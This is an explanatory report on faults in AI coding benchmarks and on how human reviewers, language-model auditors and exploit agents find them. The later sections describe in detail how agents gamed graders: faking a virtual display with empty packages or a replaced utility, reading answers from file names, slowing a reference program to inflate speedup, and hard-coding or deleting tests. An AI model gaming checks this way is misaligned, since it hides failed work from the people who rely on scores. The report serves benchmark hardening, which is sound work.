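Rankings are less stable when agents have similar scores. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests that their two judges had flagged on SWE-bench Verified, then regraded 2,186 failed fixes from the top 30 submissions, and 61% passed. If these were all correct, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places. This is an upper limit, because a loosened test can also let wrong fixes through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes for those tasks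 passed.

Faults can also affect some agents more than others. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the line predicts and rose three places, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex software gained less than predicted. Time limits affect agents particularly unevenly because they penalise slow ones. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic agent software. When the limits were 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. A limit that is too tight for a valid solution could therefore lower the rank of a slow but capable agent.

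### Why reviewers miss faults

Reviewers can usually see a task's reference solution and tests when they judge it, which *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes as the established procedure. A reviewer who has just read a fix containing *get_annotation* may see nothing odd in a test that uses that name.

Aggarwal and Hu hid the original fix from their language models to avoid this effect. They also tested showing the models the fix, which changed five of 138 verdicts, while repeating the original run changed six. The models' accuracy did not measurably change, though they agreed with each other more. This is some evidence against the explanation, but people may react differently from language models.

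Reviewers also cannot think of every valid solution. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a form for entering dates crashes when the year is very large. The bug report asks only that it not crash, but the tests require it to return the exact text "0-0-0". To notice that the tests are too strict, a reviewer has to think of another reasonable result, such as returning the date as the user entered it, which the form already did with other invalid dates. Having three reviewers helps less than it seems to, because they may all miss the same solution. Buchanan and colleagues add that stronger agents find valid approaches that a task's author never expected.

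Reviewers often disagree even when they consider the same question, as OpenAI's did. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* used their labels to build a new dataset. It kept only tasks on which all the reviewers agreed, then removed by hand those where they had agreed on a wrong label. This left 1,076 of the 1,699 tasks for judging the bug reports and 833, about half, for judging the tests.

People doing similar work disagree to a similar degree. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between two people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) reports a median kappa of 0.57 between two researchers who labelled the kinds of information in SWE-bench Verified's bug reports. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) reports an average of about 0.60 between developers judging program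 repairs. Neither figure measures the review of tasks, but both suggest that disagreement is normal when people judge code and bug reports. OpenAI's veto rule catches faults that only one reviewer notices, but not those that all three miss.

Reviewers' training may matter too. *Multi-SWE-bench* used outsourced reviewers, gave each of them an hour of training, and had an internal team of 14 experienced engineers check their work.

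Some faults appear only after the review. The 12 Terminal-Bench tasks with changed dependencies could have been sound in November 2025 and broken a few months later. According to Buchanan and colleagues, every fault of this kind also broke the task's reference solution, so rerunning that solution would have revealed it.

Other faults appear only when somebody runs the tasks on different equipment or with different agent software. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that download software from outside services. These services limit requests, so downloads can fail when many tasks run at once. Z.ai found that Claude Code crashed in some environments because they lacked a small utility program. Z.ai reports that fixing the environments, without changing the instructions, raised Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

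Epoch AI leaves out 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers. Some of their tests need network access, and others depend on incompatible software versions. Eleven of the 16 have been solved at least once elsewhere, so most of them can be solved in a suitable environment. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 tasks and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489, so published scores on the benchmark do not always cover the same tasks.

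### What the reviews achieved

Expert review can catch most faulty tasks and still leave many in the benchmark. OpenAI removed about 1,160 of the 1,699 SWE-bench tasks its reviewers examined, leaving about 540. If 16.4% of those were faulty, as the later audit implies for the final 500, about 88 faulty tasks got through. Nobody knows how many of the removed tasks were really faulty. If half of them were, the reviewers caught 580 of 668 faulty tasks, or 87%, and reduced the share of faulty tasks from about 39% to 16%. If 23% of the remaining tasks were faulty, which is Aggarwal and Hu's figure, the reviewers would still have caught 82% on the same assumption.

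The remaining faults also mattered less when OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks then, so the 82 faulty ones could explain at most a quarter of its failures. The later score of 80.9% corresponds to only about 95 failures, and the same 82 tasks could account for most of them.

The Terminal-Bench results support this explanation. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, and the two weakest agents' scores fell slightly after the repairs. Fixing a grader that rejects correct work does not help an agent that cannot solve the task.

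Strong agents also make faults easier to find. The reviewers in 2024 had to imagine which correct solutions a test might reject. By 2026, OpenAI could start from the tasks that o3 kept failing, and Buchanan and colleagues could read transcripts of leading agents. This helps mainly with false fails, because a false pass is recorded as a success and gives nobody a reason to look at the task again.

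## Can language models do the reviewing instead?

A language model can compare a task's instruction with its tests much as an expert does, for hundreds of tasks and at little cost. In the audits that compared models with people, models found roughly two thirds to four fifths of the faults that people confirmed. Between 14% and 43% of the tasks or findings the models flagged did not match a confirmed fault. The benchmark teams that use models as reviewers therefore use them to select tasks that need attention and leave the decision to a person.

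### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI compared human and language-model reviewers on SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark five months earlier as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate had since reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months before.

People had reviewed these tasks before release. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) report that writers for *SWE-Bench Pro* added a list of requirements to each problem description and named any functions or classes that the tests relied on, to prevent false fails like the one over *get_annotation* in SWE-bench Verified. Engineers built the environments, and the team ran each reference solution several times to exclude tests with unstable results. Reviewers then dropped tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. This last step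 could only remove tests, so it could not fix a task that had too few.

OpenAI began its audit with an automatic filter, which read each task's instruction, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, and two groups then reviewed them in parallel. In one, agents that could access the code and run the tests examined each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view from the instruction, tests and reference solution before they were allowed to see the filter's analysis.

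| | Agents with a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Main fault is tests that check too little (share of all 731) | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers were stricter than the agents and more often found several faults in one task. The two groups' fault categories overlapped in 74% of cases, but they probably agreed more often on whether a task was broken. OpenAI says that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. "Flagged" presumably refers to the 200 tasks that the agents had called broken, since the engineers judged only 249 of the original 286 broken. If so, the engineers confirmed all 200 and added 49 more.

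The gap was widest for tests that check too little. One reason may be that the agents studied how attempts commonly failed, which seldom exposes a weak test, while the engineers started by comparing the tests with the instruction.

The comparison has two limits. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so any faults it missed are absent from both counts. The engineers also knew that every task they saw had been flagged. If OpenAI had mixed in some unflagged tasks without telling them, it could have measured how many faults the filter missed and how often engineers call a sound task broken. Without that check, the agents may have overlooked faults in the extra 49 tasks, or the engineers may have judged those tasks too severely.

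### Other audits of the same tasks

OpenAI has an interest in which public benchmarks people trust, because it reports its own models' scores on them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in a ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. But OpenAI had to withdraw its own recommendation, and other researchers have since found similar problems.

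Aggarwal and Hu at Purdue University applied their two-model check to all 731 tasks. The models flagged 258 (35%) for overly strict tests alone, compared with 23% on SWE-bench Verified. To estimate how many faults the check misses, they used 45 SWE-bench Pro tasks that another team had already repaired for this fault, and the models caught 35. They had no comparable set of sound SWE-bench Pro tasks for measuring false alarms, but on SWE-bench Verified the models wrongly flagged 4% of tasks that reviewers and agents agreed were sound.

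The formula that corrects a score for a grader's errors can also correct a count of flagged tasks. If the models catch 78% of faulty tasks and wrongly flag 4% of sound ones, the true share of tasks with overly strict tests is

**(0.353 − 0.04)/(0.78 − 0.04) = 0.42**

or 42%. If they wrongly flag 15% of sound tasks, the answer falls to 32%. The second case is possible, because the sound tasks in the experiment were unusually clear. The two models also agreed less on the full benchmarks, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, than on the tasks chosen for the experiment, where it was 0.82.

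Scale AI had more reason to defend the benchmark, but its own revision, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), changed even more tasks. It repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. In 223 cases the team changed only files used in grading, and many of the edits to instructions just stated a value or a name that the tests already required. The totals therefore don't mean that two thirds of the tasks had been rejecting correct work.

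Their work also shows how much a review by models can miss. Two audits by language models flagged 200 tasks, not necessarily the same 200 that OpenAI's agents called broken. In the first audit, which accounted for 161 of the tasks, a model compared each instruction with the tests and reference solution without running anything, and a human auditor checked its flags. The second audit examined the failures of four combinations of model and agent software and flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed. In one of these, the instruction told the agent to name an application after its folder. Two agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample", a mismatch that is easy to miss when reading the task but obvious once a sensible solution fails.

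A final review of the whole benchmark then led to 116 more instruction edits on tasks outside the groups already flagged and repaired. Of the 119 repairs for requirements that appeared only in the tests, 25 came from the models' confirmed flags and 94 from this final review.

### An audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude

The SWE-bench Pro audits mostly found tests that reject correct work. An independent researcher looked for tests that accept incorrect work in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which its team had presented as a "better verified" version. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instruction, files, reference solution and tests for each of the 89 tasks, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the work. Claude gave fourteen tasks a 3 and one task a 2.

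The researcher checked these fifteen himself. Two were false alarms, and he lacked the expertise to judge three. He agreed that the tests had real gaps in the other ten, which make up 11% of the benchmark. As the three undecided tasks show, a model can flag problems in any field, but someone who knows the field still has to confirm them.

Claude gave its lowest rating to a task called *fix-git*. In this task, a website's code is stored in Git, a program that records each saved version of a project. Some changes have become detached from the project's main line of versions, and the agent has to find them and merge them back in. The tests compared the website's files with correct copies but didn't check whether a merge had taken place. The agent could read the folder containing the correct copies, so it could pass by copying them. The invented log task has the same two faults.

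Terminal-Bench's reviewers and their exploit agent had both examined *fix-git*, yet it was released with this weakness. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because Opus 4.5 did not exist when they built the benchmark. The weakness also had little effect on scores. When the team changed the task's environment and tests for version 2.1, the average pass rate fell only from 98.3% to 95.0%, according to Buchanan and colleagues. Nearly all the agents could do the merge, so few of the earlier passes can have depended on copying.

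Claude also found an error in *regex-log*, a task in which the agent writes a search pattern for lines in a log. The reference solution broke the instruction by accepting some internet addresses with leading zeros. No test included such an address, so the error did not affect the grade. The task is not among the 28 that version 2.1 repaired.

The two false alarms had different causes. In a chess task, Claude said the tests left out certain unusual cases, but the tests included them in a form that was hard to recognise. In a task about extracting moves from a video, Claude objected that the tests required only 90% accuracy, but the instruction stated that threshold. The team later repaired the video task because something it depended on had changed, but Claude had not mentioned that problem.

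The same researcher used a similar method on 100 random SWE-bench Pro tasks, this time also looking for tests that were too strict. In many cases the tests barely checked the feature that the agent had to add. To pass one task's tests, an agent had to reproduce a bug from the project's original developers, who had made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of" and written tests to match.

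### How often the models are right

How good a model is at reviewing depends on the share of real faults it catches and the share of its flags that are right. The second is easier to measure, because people only need to check the flagged tasks. Measuring the first also requires knowing which faults the model missed.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, tested their auditing agent against 21 faults that the Terminal-Bench team had decided to fix without seeing the agent's findings. The agent found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. Buchanan and colleagues tested their system against the 28 tasks repaired in version 2.1 of the benchmark, which is a weaker test because the system had helped choose the repairs. They also tried it on 34 tasks chosen at random from Harbor-Index, a collection that the Harbor team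 was assembling from 29 benchmarks. People reviewed all 34 tasks, including those that the system had passed.

| Audit | Faults caught | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 14 of 21 (67%) | 58% |
| Buchanan and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71% | 57% |
| Buchanan and colleagues, Harbor-Index | 12 of at least 15 faulty tasks | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | Not measured | At most 155 of 200 (78%) |

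The 58% is probably too low, because a flag counted as wrong whenever the Terminal-Bench team had not fixed the fault. Wang and colleagues checked 11 findings on other tasks by hand, and 8 were correct. On Harbor-Index, the missed faults were a wrong reference answer, a grader that could give different results for the same work, and a question with two plausible answers. Repeated runs would reveal the inconsistent grader, but a reviewer needs to know the subject to catch the wrong answer and the ambiguous question.

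A model can also flag a faulty task for the wrong reason, as Claude did with the chess video. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study that found that counting every flag on a faulty task as a success can overstate the share of faults caught by up to 54 percentage points. A wrong reason matters less if a person will study the whole task afterwards, but it makes the model's suggested repair unreliable.

An audit's results also depend on the material, model and instructions it uses. Wang and colleagues ran their agent on eight benchmarks both with and without transcripts of earlier runs. With only the task files, the agent found on average just 53% of the major faults that it found with the transcripts. Similarly, agents' failures on SWE-bench Pro exposed 39 more suspect tasks. In Aggarwal and Hu's main experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 18% of sound tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 only 4%. Requiring both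 models to agree removed most of GPT's false alarms, but the pair did no better than Claude alone. When the researchers shortened the detailed instructions to one paragraph for a preliminary set of tasks, the share of faults caught fell from 81% to 72%.

These error rates make totals from very large audits hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues examined 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7%. They checked 56 of the major findings from 12 leading benchmarks by hand and fully confirmed 73%. The total therefore includes many flags that a person would reject, and it leaves out an unknown number of faults.

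### What each reviewer does better

The clearest advantage of models is cost. *Who Guards the Benchmarks? (2026)* reports that five models audited 50 complex tasks for less than $15, or about 6 cents per task for each model. In another benchmark, on scientific programming, the same method found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. By comparison, the 23 engineers on SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours judging the 200 flagged tasks, about two hours each. At that rate, reviewing all 731 would have taken almost 1,500 hours. The risk is that if people don't review the tasks that models pass, they will miss any faulty ones among them.

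Because models are cheap to run, they can also review a task again each time somebody changes it. Their reviews are fairly consistent. In Buchanan and colleagues' audit, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on the main category of fault, or that there was no fault, with a kappa of 0.80. The people who reviewed SWE-bench in 2024 agreed far less, although they answered different questions. But two models can agree and both be wrong. Cheaper models agreed poorly on which tasks had broken because of outside changes, so Buchanan and colleagues rely on rerunning the reference solution to find those tasks.

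People are better than models at deciding what an instruction can fairly require. In *Veritas (2026)*, one model looked for defects in graders and a second tried to refute its findings, rejecting 565 of them. Only 4% of the rejected findings rested on misread code or invented numbers, while 83% described intended behaviour or exaggerated how serious the problem was. The first model had usually read the code correctly but misjudged whether the behaviour was a fault. Similarly, the engineers on SWE-bench Pro rejected the models' flags on 45 tasks, and on 26 of these the model had claimed that the instruction gave away the solution. Whether a detail is a necessary requirement or a giveaway depends on what the task is supposed to test, which can't be determined from the code.

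One way to answer such questions is to have a person attempt the task. Whenever Dan and colleagues corrected a flagged instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a program from the new text alone. The team accepted the correction only if that program passed the hidden tests. This check doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the wording. A pass shows that the instruction contains enough information for at least one competent reader, but not that every reasonable solution would pass.

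A program can settle some disputes about graders as well. *Veritas* counts a defect as confirmed only after running an example of it against the real grader, and some other automatic audits build working attacks. Such tests work best for false passes, because a single wrong solution that passes proves the grader is faulty. Aggarwal and Hu point out that when a grader rejects a solution, somebody has to decide that the solution was correct before the rejection counts as evidence of a fault.

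### New tasks or continuous audits

OpenAI's audit traced the problem to the source of the tasks, because developers had written the bug reports and tests for one another. OpenAI therefore wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models, with people overseeing the whole process. It did not recommend an existing benchmark to replace SWE-bench Pro.

Buchanan and colleagues argue for continuous audits instead. In their system, one agent gathers transcripts and users' complaints, another looks for faults and proposes a repair, and a third challenges the result and runs the reference solution. The agents cannot change the benchmark themselves, and a maintainer decides on every proposal. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* recommends starting such audits while a benchmark is still being built. The *Longtail-SWE (2026)* team did this for its benchmark of less common programming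 languages. People and four language models reviewed the 237 candidate tasks using 5,688 recorded attempts, and the team dropped 35 tasks that it could not validate.

The history of Terminal-Bench supports auditing tasks continuously, even when they are written as OpenAI recommends. Contributors wrote its 89 tasks for the benchmark, but 28 still needed repair, 12 of them at least partly because something outside the task had changed after release. Even after an audit, a test written for one particular fix cannot fairly measure other solutions until somebody rewrites it. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 SWE-bench Pro tasks with inadequate tests because their engineers did not write new tests.

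Terminal-Bench now uses both approaches, since its review process includes a version of Buchanan and colleagues' audit. Some weak graders still get through. *Veritas* examined 66 tasks from version 4.0 and found 6 whose graders accepted a deliberately corrupted result.

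## How is an agent used to test each task for ways to game the grader?

An exploit agent submits work that doesn't meet the task's instruction. If the grader passes that work, the exploit succeeded. Terminal-Bench and several research teams run this test on every task.

### From attack to repair

Suppose a team checks the invented log task, whose author has left the stored answers inside the container. The team first runs an ordinary agent on the task to confirm that honest work can pass and to collect transcripts of honest attempts to compare with later ones.

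The exploit agent then gets the same container and instruction, with a paragraph added. In the version used on terminal benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues told the agent not to solve the task the normal way and to look for the easiest way to fake a pass. An agent attacking the log task might search the container, find the stored answers and copy them. The harness then runs the unmodified grader, since the aim is to learn what it accepts. If the attempt fails, the team can let the agent try again with a summary of what went wrong.

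An agent that passes may have done the task rather than exploited a weakness in the grader. Counting server errors, for example, takes a few lines of code, which may be easier than finding a trick. An LLM judge therefore reads the transcript and the grader's output and sorts the passes into honest solutions and hacks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) publishes the instructions for one such judge. The judge must not label a run as both an honest solution and a successful hack. It separates serious exploits from minor shortcuts and records near misses, in which the agent found a real weakness but still failed the grader.

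A person then reads the transcripts of the supposed hacks to confirm that the agent avoided the work. This sometimes requires deciding what the task was asking for. In one task described by Zhong and colleagues, an agent had to capture network traffic to find out where a program was sending suspicious requests. Instead, it read the addresses in the program's source code and reported them correctly. Zhong and colleagues count this as an exploit because the grader never checked for captured traffic. But Bercovich argues that a grader should check the outcome and leave the method to the agent, except where checking the method prevents cheating. By that standard, the agent did nothing wrong, and the task's author should have hidden the addresses from anyone reading the code.

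Once a person confirms a hack, the team fixes the grader or the environment, or drops the task. After a fix, the team runs the exploit agent again because it may find another way to pass.

### A grader that never looked at the display

SETA, a collection of 1,376 automatically generated terminal tasks, includes one task with several such ways to pass. The agent has to prepare a server that takes screenshots of web pages at three screen sizes. The server has no monitor, so the agent must install a driver that creates a virtual display and configure it to offer all three sizes. The grader relied on signs of this display, such as the sizes listed by a standard utility.

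Agents in Zhong and colleagues' audit found three independent ways to fake these signs. They could install empty packages with the right names, so that the system listed the driver as present. They could run an idle program that looked like a display in the list of running programs. Or they could replace the utility with one that always reported the three expected sizes. Each time, the grader passed a server with no working display.

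A careful reviewer might have noticed that the grader never took a screenshot. But the obvious fix, making sure the utility is genuine, would block only the fake utility. From the transcripts, the team can see that it also has to deal with the fake packages and the fake program.

### What an attempt finds that reading misses

Some weaknesses are hard to see in the tests because the tests look reasonable. One task in the audit asked for a script that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports which disks are failing. The grader ran the script on several sample files and compared its reports with the right answers, but the file names revealed which disks were healthy. An agent noticed this and wrote a script that used only the names. A reviewer comparing the tests with the instruction has little reason to study file names, but an agent sees them whenever it lists the folder.

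In another task, the agent had to rewrite scripts made for one command-line program so that they would run in a simpler one. The grader ran the scripts and checked their output, which is usually good practice. The agent added a first step to each script that made the original program run it, and left the rest unchanged. The output was correct, so the grader passed the scripts.

When an agent passes a task with fake work, this also confirms that the grader's weakness is real. Flags raised by a language model still need to be checked, since between 14% and 43% of them in the audits of the previous section did not match a confirmed fault.

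A failed attempt to game the grader is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Terminal-Bench's exploit agent missed the weakness in *fix-git* that Claude later found by reading the task. An agent may give up or never look in the right place, whereas a reader can go through every test in order.

The agent has to try to game each task separately because most of these weaknesses are in the task's own files or tests. Knowing that file names reveal the answers in the disk task does not help it find the missing screenshot in the display task. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of tasks that agents have gamed, reports that the exploits it collects are specific to each task, which makes them harder to fix than a weakness in the shared harness.

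### Terminal-Bench 2.0's own check

Zhong and colleagues report that an exploit agent attempted each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task once and that people reviewed the transcripts. In their one-sentence account, part of a survey of related work, they don't name the model, say whether the agent could see the tests, or report how many tasks the team changed as a result. The account is second-hand, but Zhong's co-author Bercovich reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench.

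There were only 89 tasks, so people could read every transcript and the check did not depend on an LLM judge. A human reader may also notice that an agent came close to a hack and then gave up. However, a single attempt can easily miss a weakness that a second one would find.

The project has since automated part of the work with a version of the check, built by Bercovich, that runs on every proposed task before it goes live. Zeng and colleagues report that the official Terminal-Bench repository also uses an earlier version of their own system for finding and repairing exploits.

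### An audit of five benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues audited 1,968 tasks from five terminal benchmarks: the original Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Pro, OpenThoughts-TB-dev and SETA. The exploit agents used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and could not see the graders' code. They gamed 323 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A total of 4,848 runs passed, and an LLM judge classified 75% of them as hacks.

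Two months earlier, Bercovich and colleagues had described how the audit worked. In the first stage, agents given several versions of an instruction to cheat made more than 40,000 attempts, an average of over 20 per task. At least one attempt succeeded on each of 395 tasks. The second stage concentrated on those tasks. After more attempts, automatic classification and some checking by hand, the team confirmed that 331 tasks could be gamed.

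The 4,848 passing runs match the second stage, when agents made 6,289 attempts on tasks that they had already gamed or seemed to have gamed. The 75% therefore doesn't predict what a team would see on an ordinary set of tasks. If a grader has no weakness, an agent can pass only by solving the task, even if it tries to cheat.

The figures for the three models show why the judge has to sort the passes:

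| Model | Attempts | Passed the grader | Judged to be hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 87% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 70% | 61% |

Opus hacked the smallest share because it solved the task honestly in 1,027 runs, despite the instruction to cheat. Counting every pass as a hack would make Opus look like the most successful attacker. Zeng and colleagues later told their exploit agents to stop and report if they could find no way to cheat, rather than complete the task normally.

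Most of the hacks exploited tests that checked too little. Bercovich and colleagues classified 62% of the hacks as work that passes the tests but contains no real logic, and 29% as made-up output. Agents read the grader's code or an answer key in 15% of the hacks, and replaced or altered system programs in 12%. Some hacks belong to more than one category.

The share of tasks gamed ranged from 12.9% in OpenThoughts-TB-dev to 24.0% in Terminal-Bench-Pro. The Terminal-Bench team used expert review and its own exploit agent to check version 2.0, but 15.7% of the tasks were still gamed, only slightly less than the 17.5% of SETA's automatically generated tasks. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks contain different kinds of work. The agents in the audit also used newer models than the Terminal-Bench team had for its check.

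### Three counts from the same transcripts

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported much higher figures for what appears to be the same audit. The same six people wrote the April and June papers, and all six also worked on the October one. All three papers give the same three models and the same 3,632 hack transcripts, but they disagree about how many tasks the agents gamed:

| | April 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
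|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks gamed | 331 | 323 | 409 |
| In SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| In the other four benchmarks | 90 | 85 | 171 |
| In Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 14 of 89 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |
| Share of 1,860 different tasks | 17.8% | 17.4% | 22.0% |

Part of the difference in percentages comes from duplicate tasks in the June total. The original Terminal-Bench shares 88 tasks with version 2.0 and 20 with OpenThoughts-TB-dev, so the June total of 1,968 includes 108 tasks twice, while the October total of 1,860 includes each task once. The June paper removed duplicates from the 323 gamed tasks but not from the total, so it gives 16% instead of 17.4%.

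The overlap doesn't explain the 86 additional tasks in October. All of them are in the four benchmarks other than SETA, and the share of tasks gamed in those four rose from about 18% to 35%. Even counting duplicates, the April dataset lists only 107 gamed tasks in those benchmarks, compared with 171 in October. The October total of 409 is also larger than the 395 tasks that passed the first stage of the audit.

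If the 3,632 transcripts cover only 331 tasks, as stated in the April dataset, the additional tasks can't all come from those transcripts. Zeng and colleagues may have included other attacks or changed the rule for counting a task, but neither the June paper nor the October paper explains the change, even in the appendices. The October paper uses April's figure of 241 SETA tasks in one experiment but 238 in its account of the audit.

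Other evidence suggests the June count was too low. Zhong and colleagues ran new attacks on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0, including 28 that the audit had listed as gameable. With three attempts per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone gamed 36 of the 77, according to an LLM judge. That makes a figure as high as 47 of 89 believable, but it doesn't show how Zeng and colleagues reached it. Until they explain the difference, 13 of 89 is best read as a minimum.

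### Attacks with and without sight of the grader

All the attacks in the audit were blind, meaning that the agent could read the instruction and explore the container but could not see the grader's source code. Ordinary agents on Terminal-Bench work under the same conditions, because the harness copies the tests into the container only after the agent has finished. In a grader-aware attack, the exploit agent also gets a read-only copy of the grader's code. Bercovich suggests a middle course of including the names and inputs of the test functions in the instruction and seeing whether agents pass more often than expected.

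An example from KernelBench shows what a blind attack can miss. Each task asks for a faster version of a calculation on a graphics processor, and the grade depends on the speedup:

**speedup = reference program's time / submitted program's time**

An agent can raise this ratio honestly by making its own program faster. On one task, a grader-aware agent slowed the reference program by making it do useless work before each measurement. The grader calculated that the submission was 93,862 times as fast as the reference program.

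No agent used this trick in 49 blind attempts, whereas grader-aware agents succeeded with it twice. Zhong and colleagues don't say how many grader-aware attempts there were, so readers can't compare the success rates. The result of 0 out of 49 also doesn't prove that blind agents can't find the trick. If each attempt independently had a 6% chance of finding it, all 49 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.94⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05).

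The blind agents may also have had the most important clue, the speedup formula. It appears in the attack instruction that Zhong and colleagues published for KernelBench, and they acknowledge that an agent could have worked out the trick from it. The source code may have helped by showing that the submitted program could access the reference program while both were running.

Zeng and colleagues later measured both kinds of attack on a larger scale. They made three attempts per task with each model and counted only the passes that an LLM judge confirmed as hacks. These are the attack success rates on the original, unrepaired tasks:

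| Model | Terminal-Bench, blind | Terminal-Bench, grader-aware | SETA, blind | SETA, grader-aware | KernelBench, blind | KernelBench, grader-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 83% | 71% | 93% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 82% | 69% | 81% | 86% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 99% | 90% | 99% | 93% | 98% |

These rates don't show how common weak graders are, because Zeng and colleagues chose these tasks for a repair experiment. The 102 Terminal-Bench tasks were ones that a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could both solve and game. The SETA tasks came from those gamed in the earlier audit.

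On Terminal-Bench, the best and worst attackers' rates differ by 47 points in blind attacks but by only 17 in grader-aware ones. Gemini could game most of the tasks once it saw what the grader checked, so its low blind rate seems to reflect poor guesses about the grader more than an inability to exploit it. A benchmark team that used Gemini for blind attacks would miss many weaknesses that Opus could find under the same conditions.

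Blind attacks better show what an agent could exploit in an ordinary run, because grader-aware attacks also reveal weaknesses that agents might never find on their own. Zhong and colleagues tried to exclude such weaknesses by telling their grader-aware agents to ignore any exploit that an agent had almost no chance of finding without the code. Zeng and colleagues dropped that restriction and assumed that the attacker already knows how the grader works, which is reasonable for a public benchmark because a later model may have seen the grader's code during training.

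### How often the judge is wrong

Zhong and colleagues checked the judge by hand on the first 49 tasks with at least one supposed hack and found no false alarms. If those tasks had been a random sample, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as about 6%, or 19 of the 323 tasks. Because they checked only tasks where the judge had reported a hack, they could not measure how many hacks it had mistaken for honest solutions.

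False alarms can greatly inflate a count of gamed tasks if one supposed hack is enough to include a task. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of honest solutions as hacks, and agents solve a sound task honestly ten times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Missed hacks matter less, because a team needs to recognise only one hack to know that a task is weak, and tasks in the Terminal Wrench dataset have an average of 11 hack transcripts each.

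Many disputed cases have no clear answer. In their experiment on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues also ran the judge on agents given only the normal instruction. It flagged five of these agents' passes as illegitimate. People who checked the five found that one flag was clearly wrong and the other four were borderline.

Gabor and colleagues compared an LLM judge with two simpler ways of detecting reward hacking. On their EvilGenie benchmark, whose test files agents can read and edit, three commercial coding agents each attempted 154 problems. Nobody told them to cheat. One method held back up to ten test cases per problem and flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Another flagged any change to the test files. The judge, a language model, read the problem and the agent's final program. People then reviewed the flagged runs:

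| Method | Runs flagged | Confirmed reward hacking | Known cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 | 7 | 7 of 14 |
| Changes to test files | 6 | 1 | 13 of 14 |
| GPT-5 as judge (two of the three agents) | 12 | 9 | 2 of about a dozen |

The held-out tests flagged four legitimate programs that were too slow or didn't handle an unusual case, and three of the heuristic solutions that work on only some inputs. They missed seven reward hacks, of which three had failed even the visible tests and four passed all the tests. The check for changed files caught the one agent that altered a test script. Its five other alarms came from an agent that deleted the tests after passing them, apparently to tidy up. The check missed every program with expected answers written into it, because an agent can copy those answers by reading the test files without changing them.

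The judge did best, and all of its misses were on problems with faulty tests. It couldn't see the test cases, so when an agent hard-coded a wrong answer to satisfy a wrong test, the program looked like an honest mistake. A judge in an exploit check therefore needs the grader's results as well as the agent's work. The judge used by Zeng and colleagues gets both, but if a transcript is too long, the software gives it only the beginning, and the decisive step may come later.

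The evidence from EvilGenie is limited. It includes only about a dozen cases of reward hacking, and people did not review most of the runs that no method had flagged, so all three methods may have missed others. The programs were also short answers to competition problems. Gabor and colleagues point out that other researchers found LLM judges much less reliable on SWE-bench, where an agent works on a large existing project. Terminal tasks can be as complicated as those in SWE-bench.

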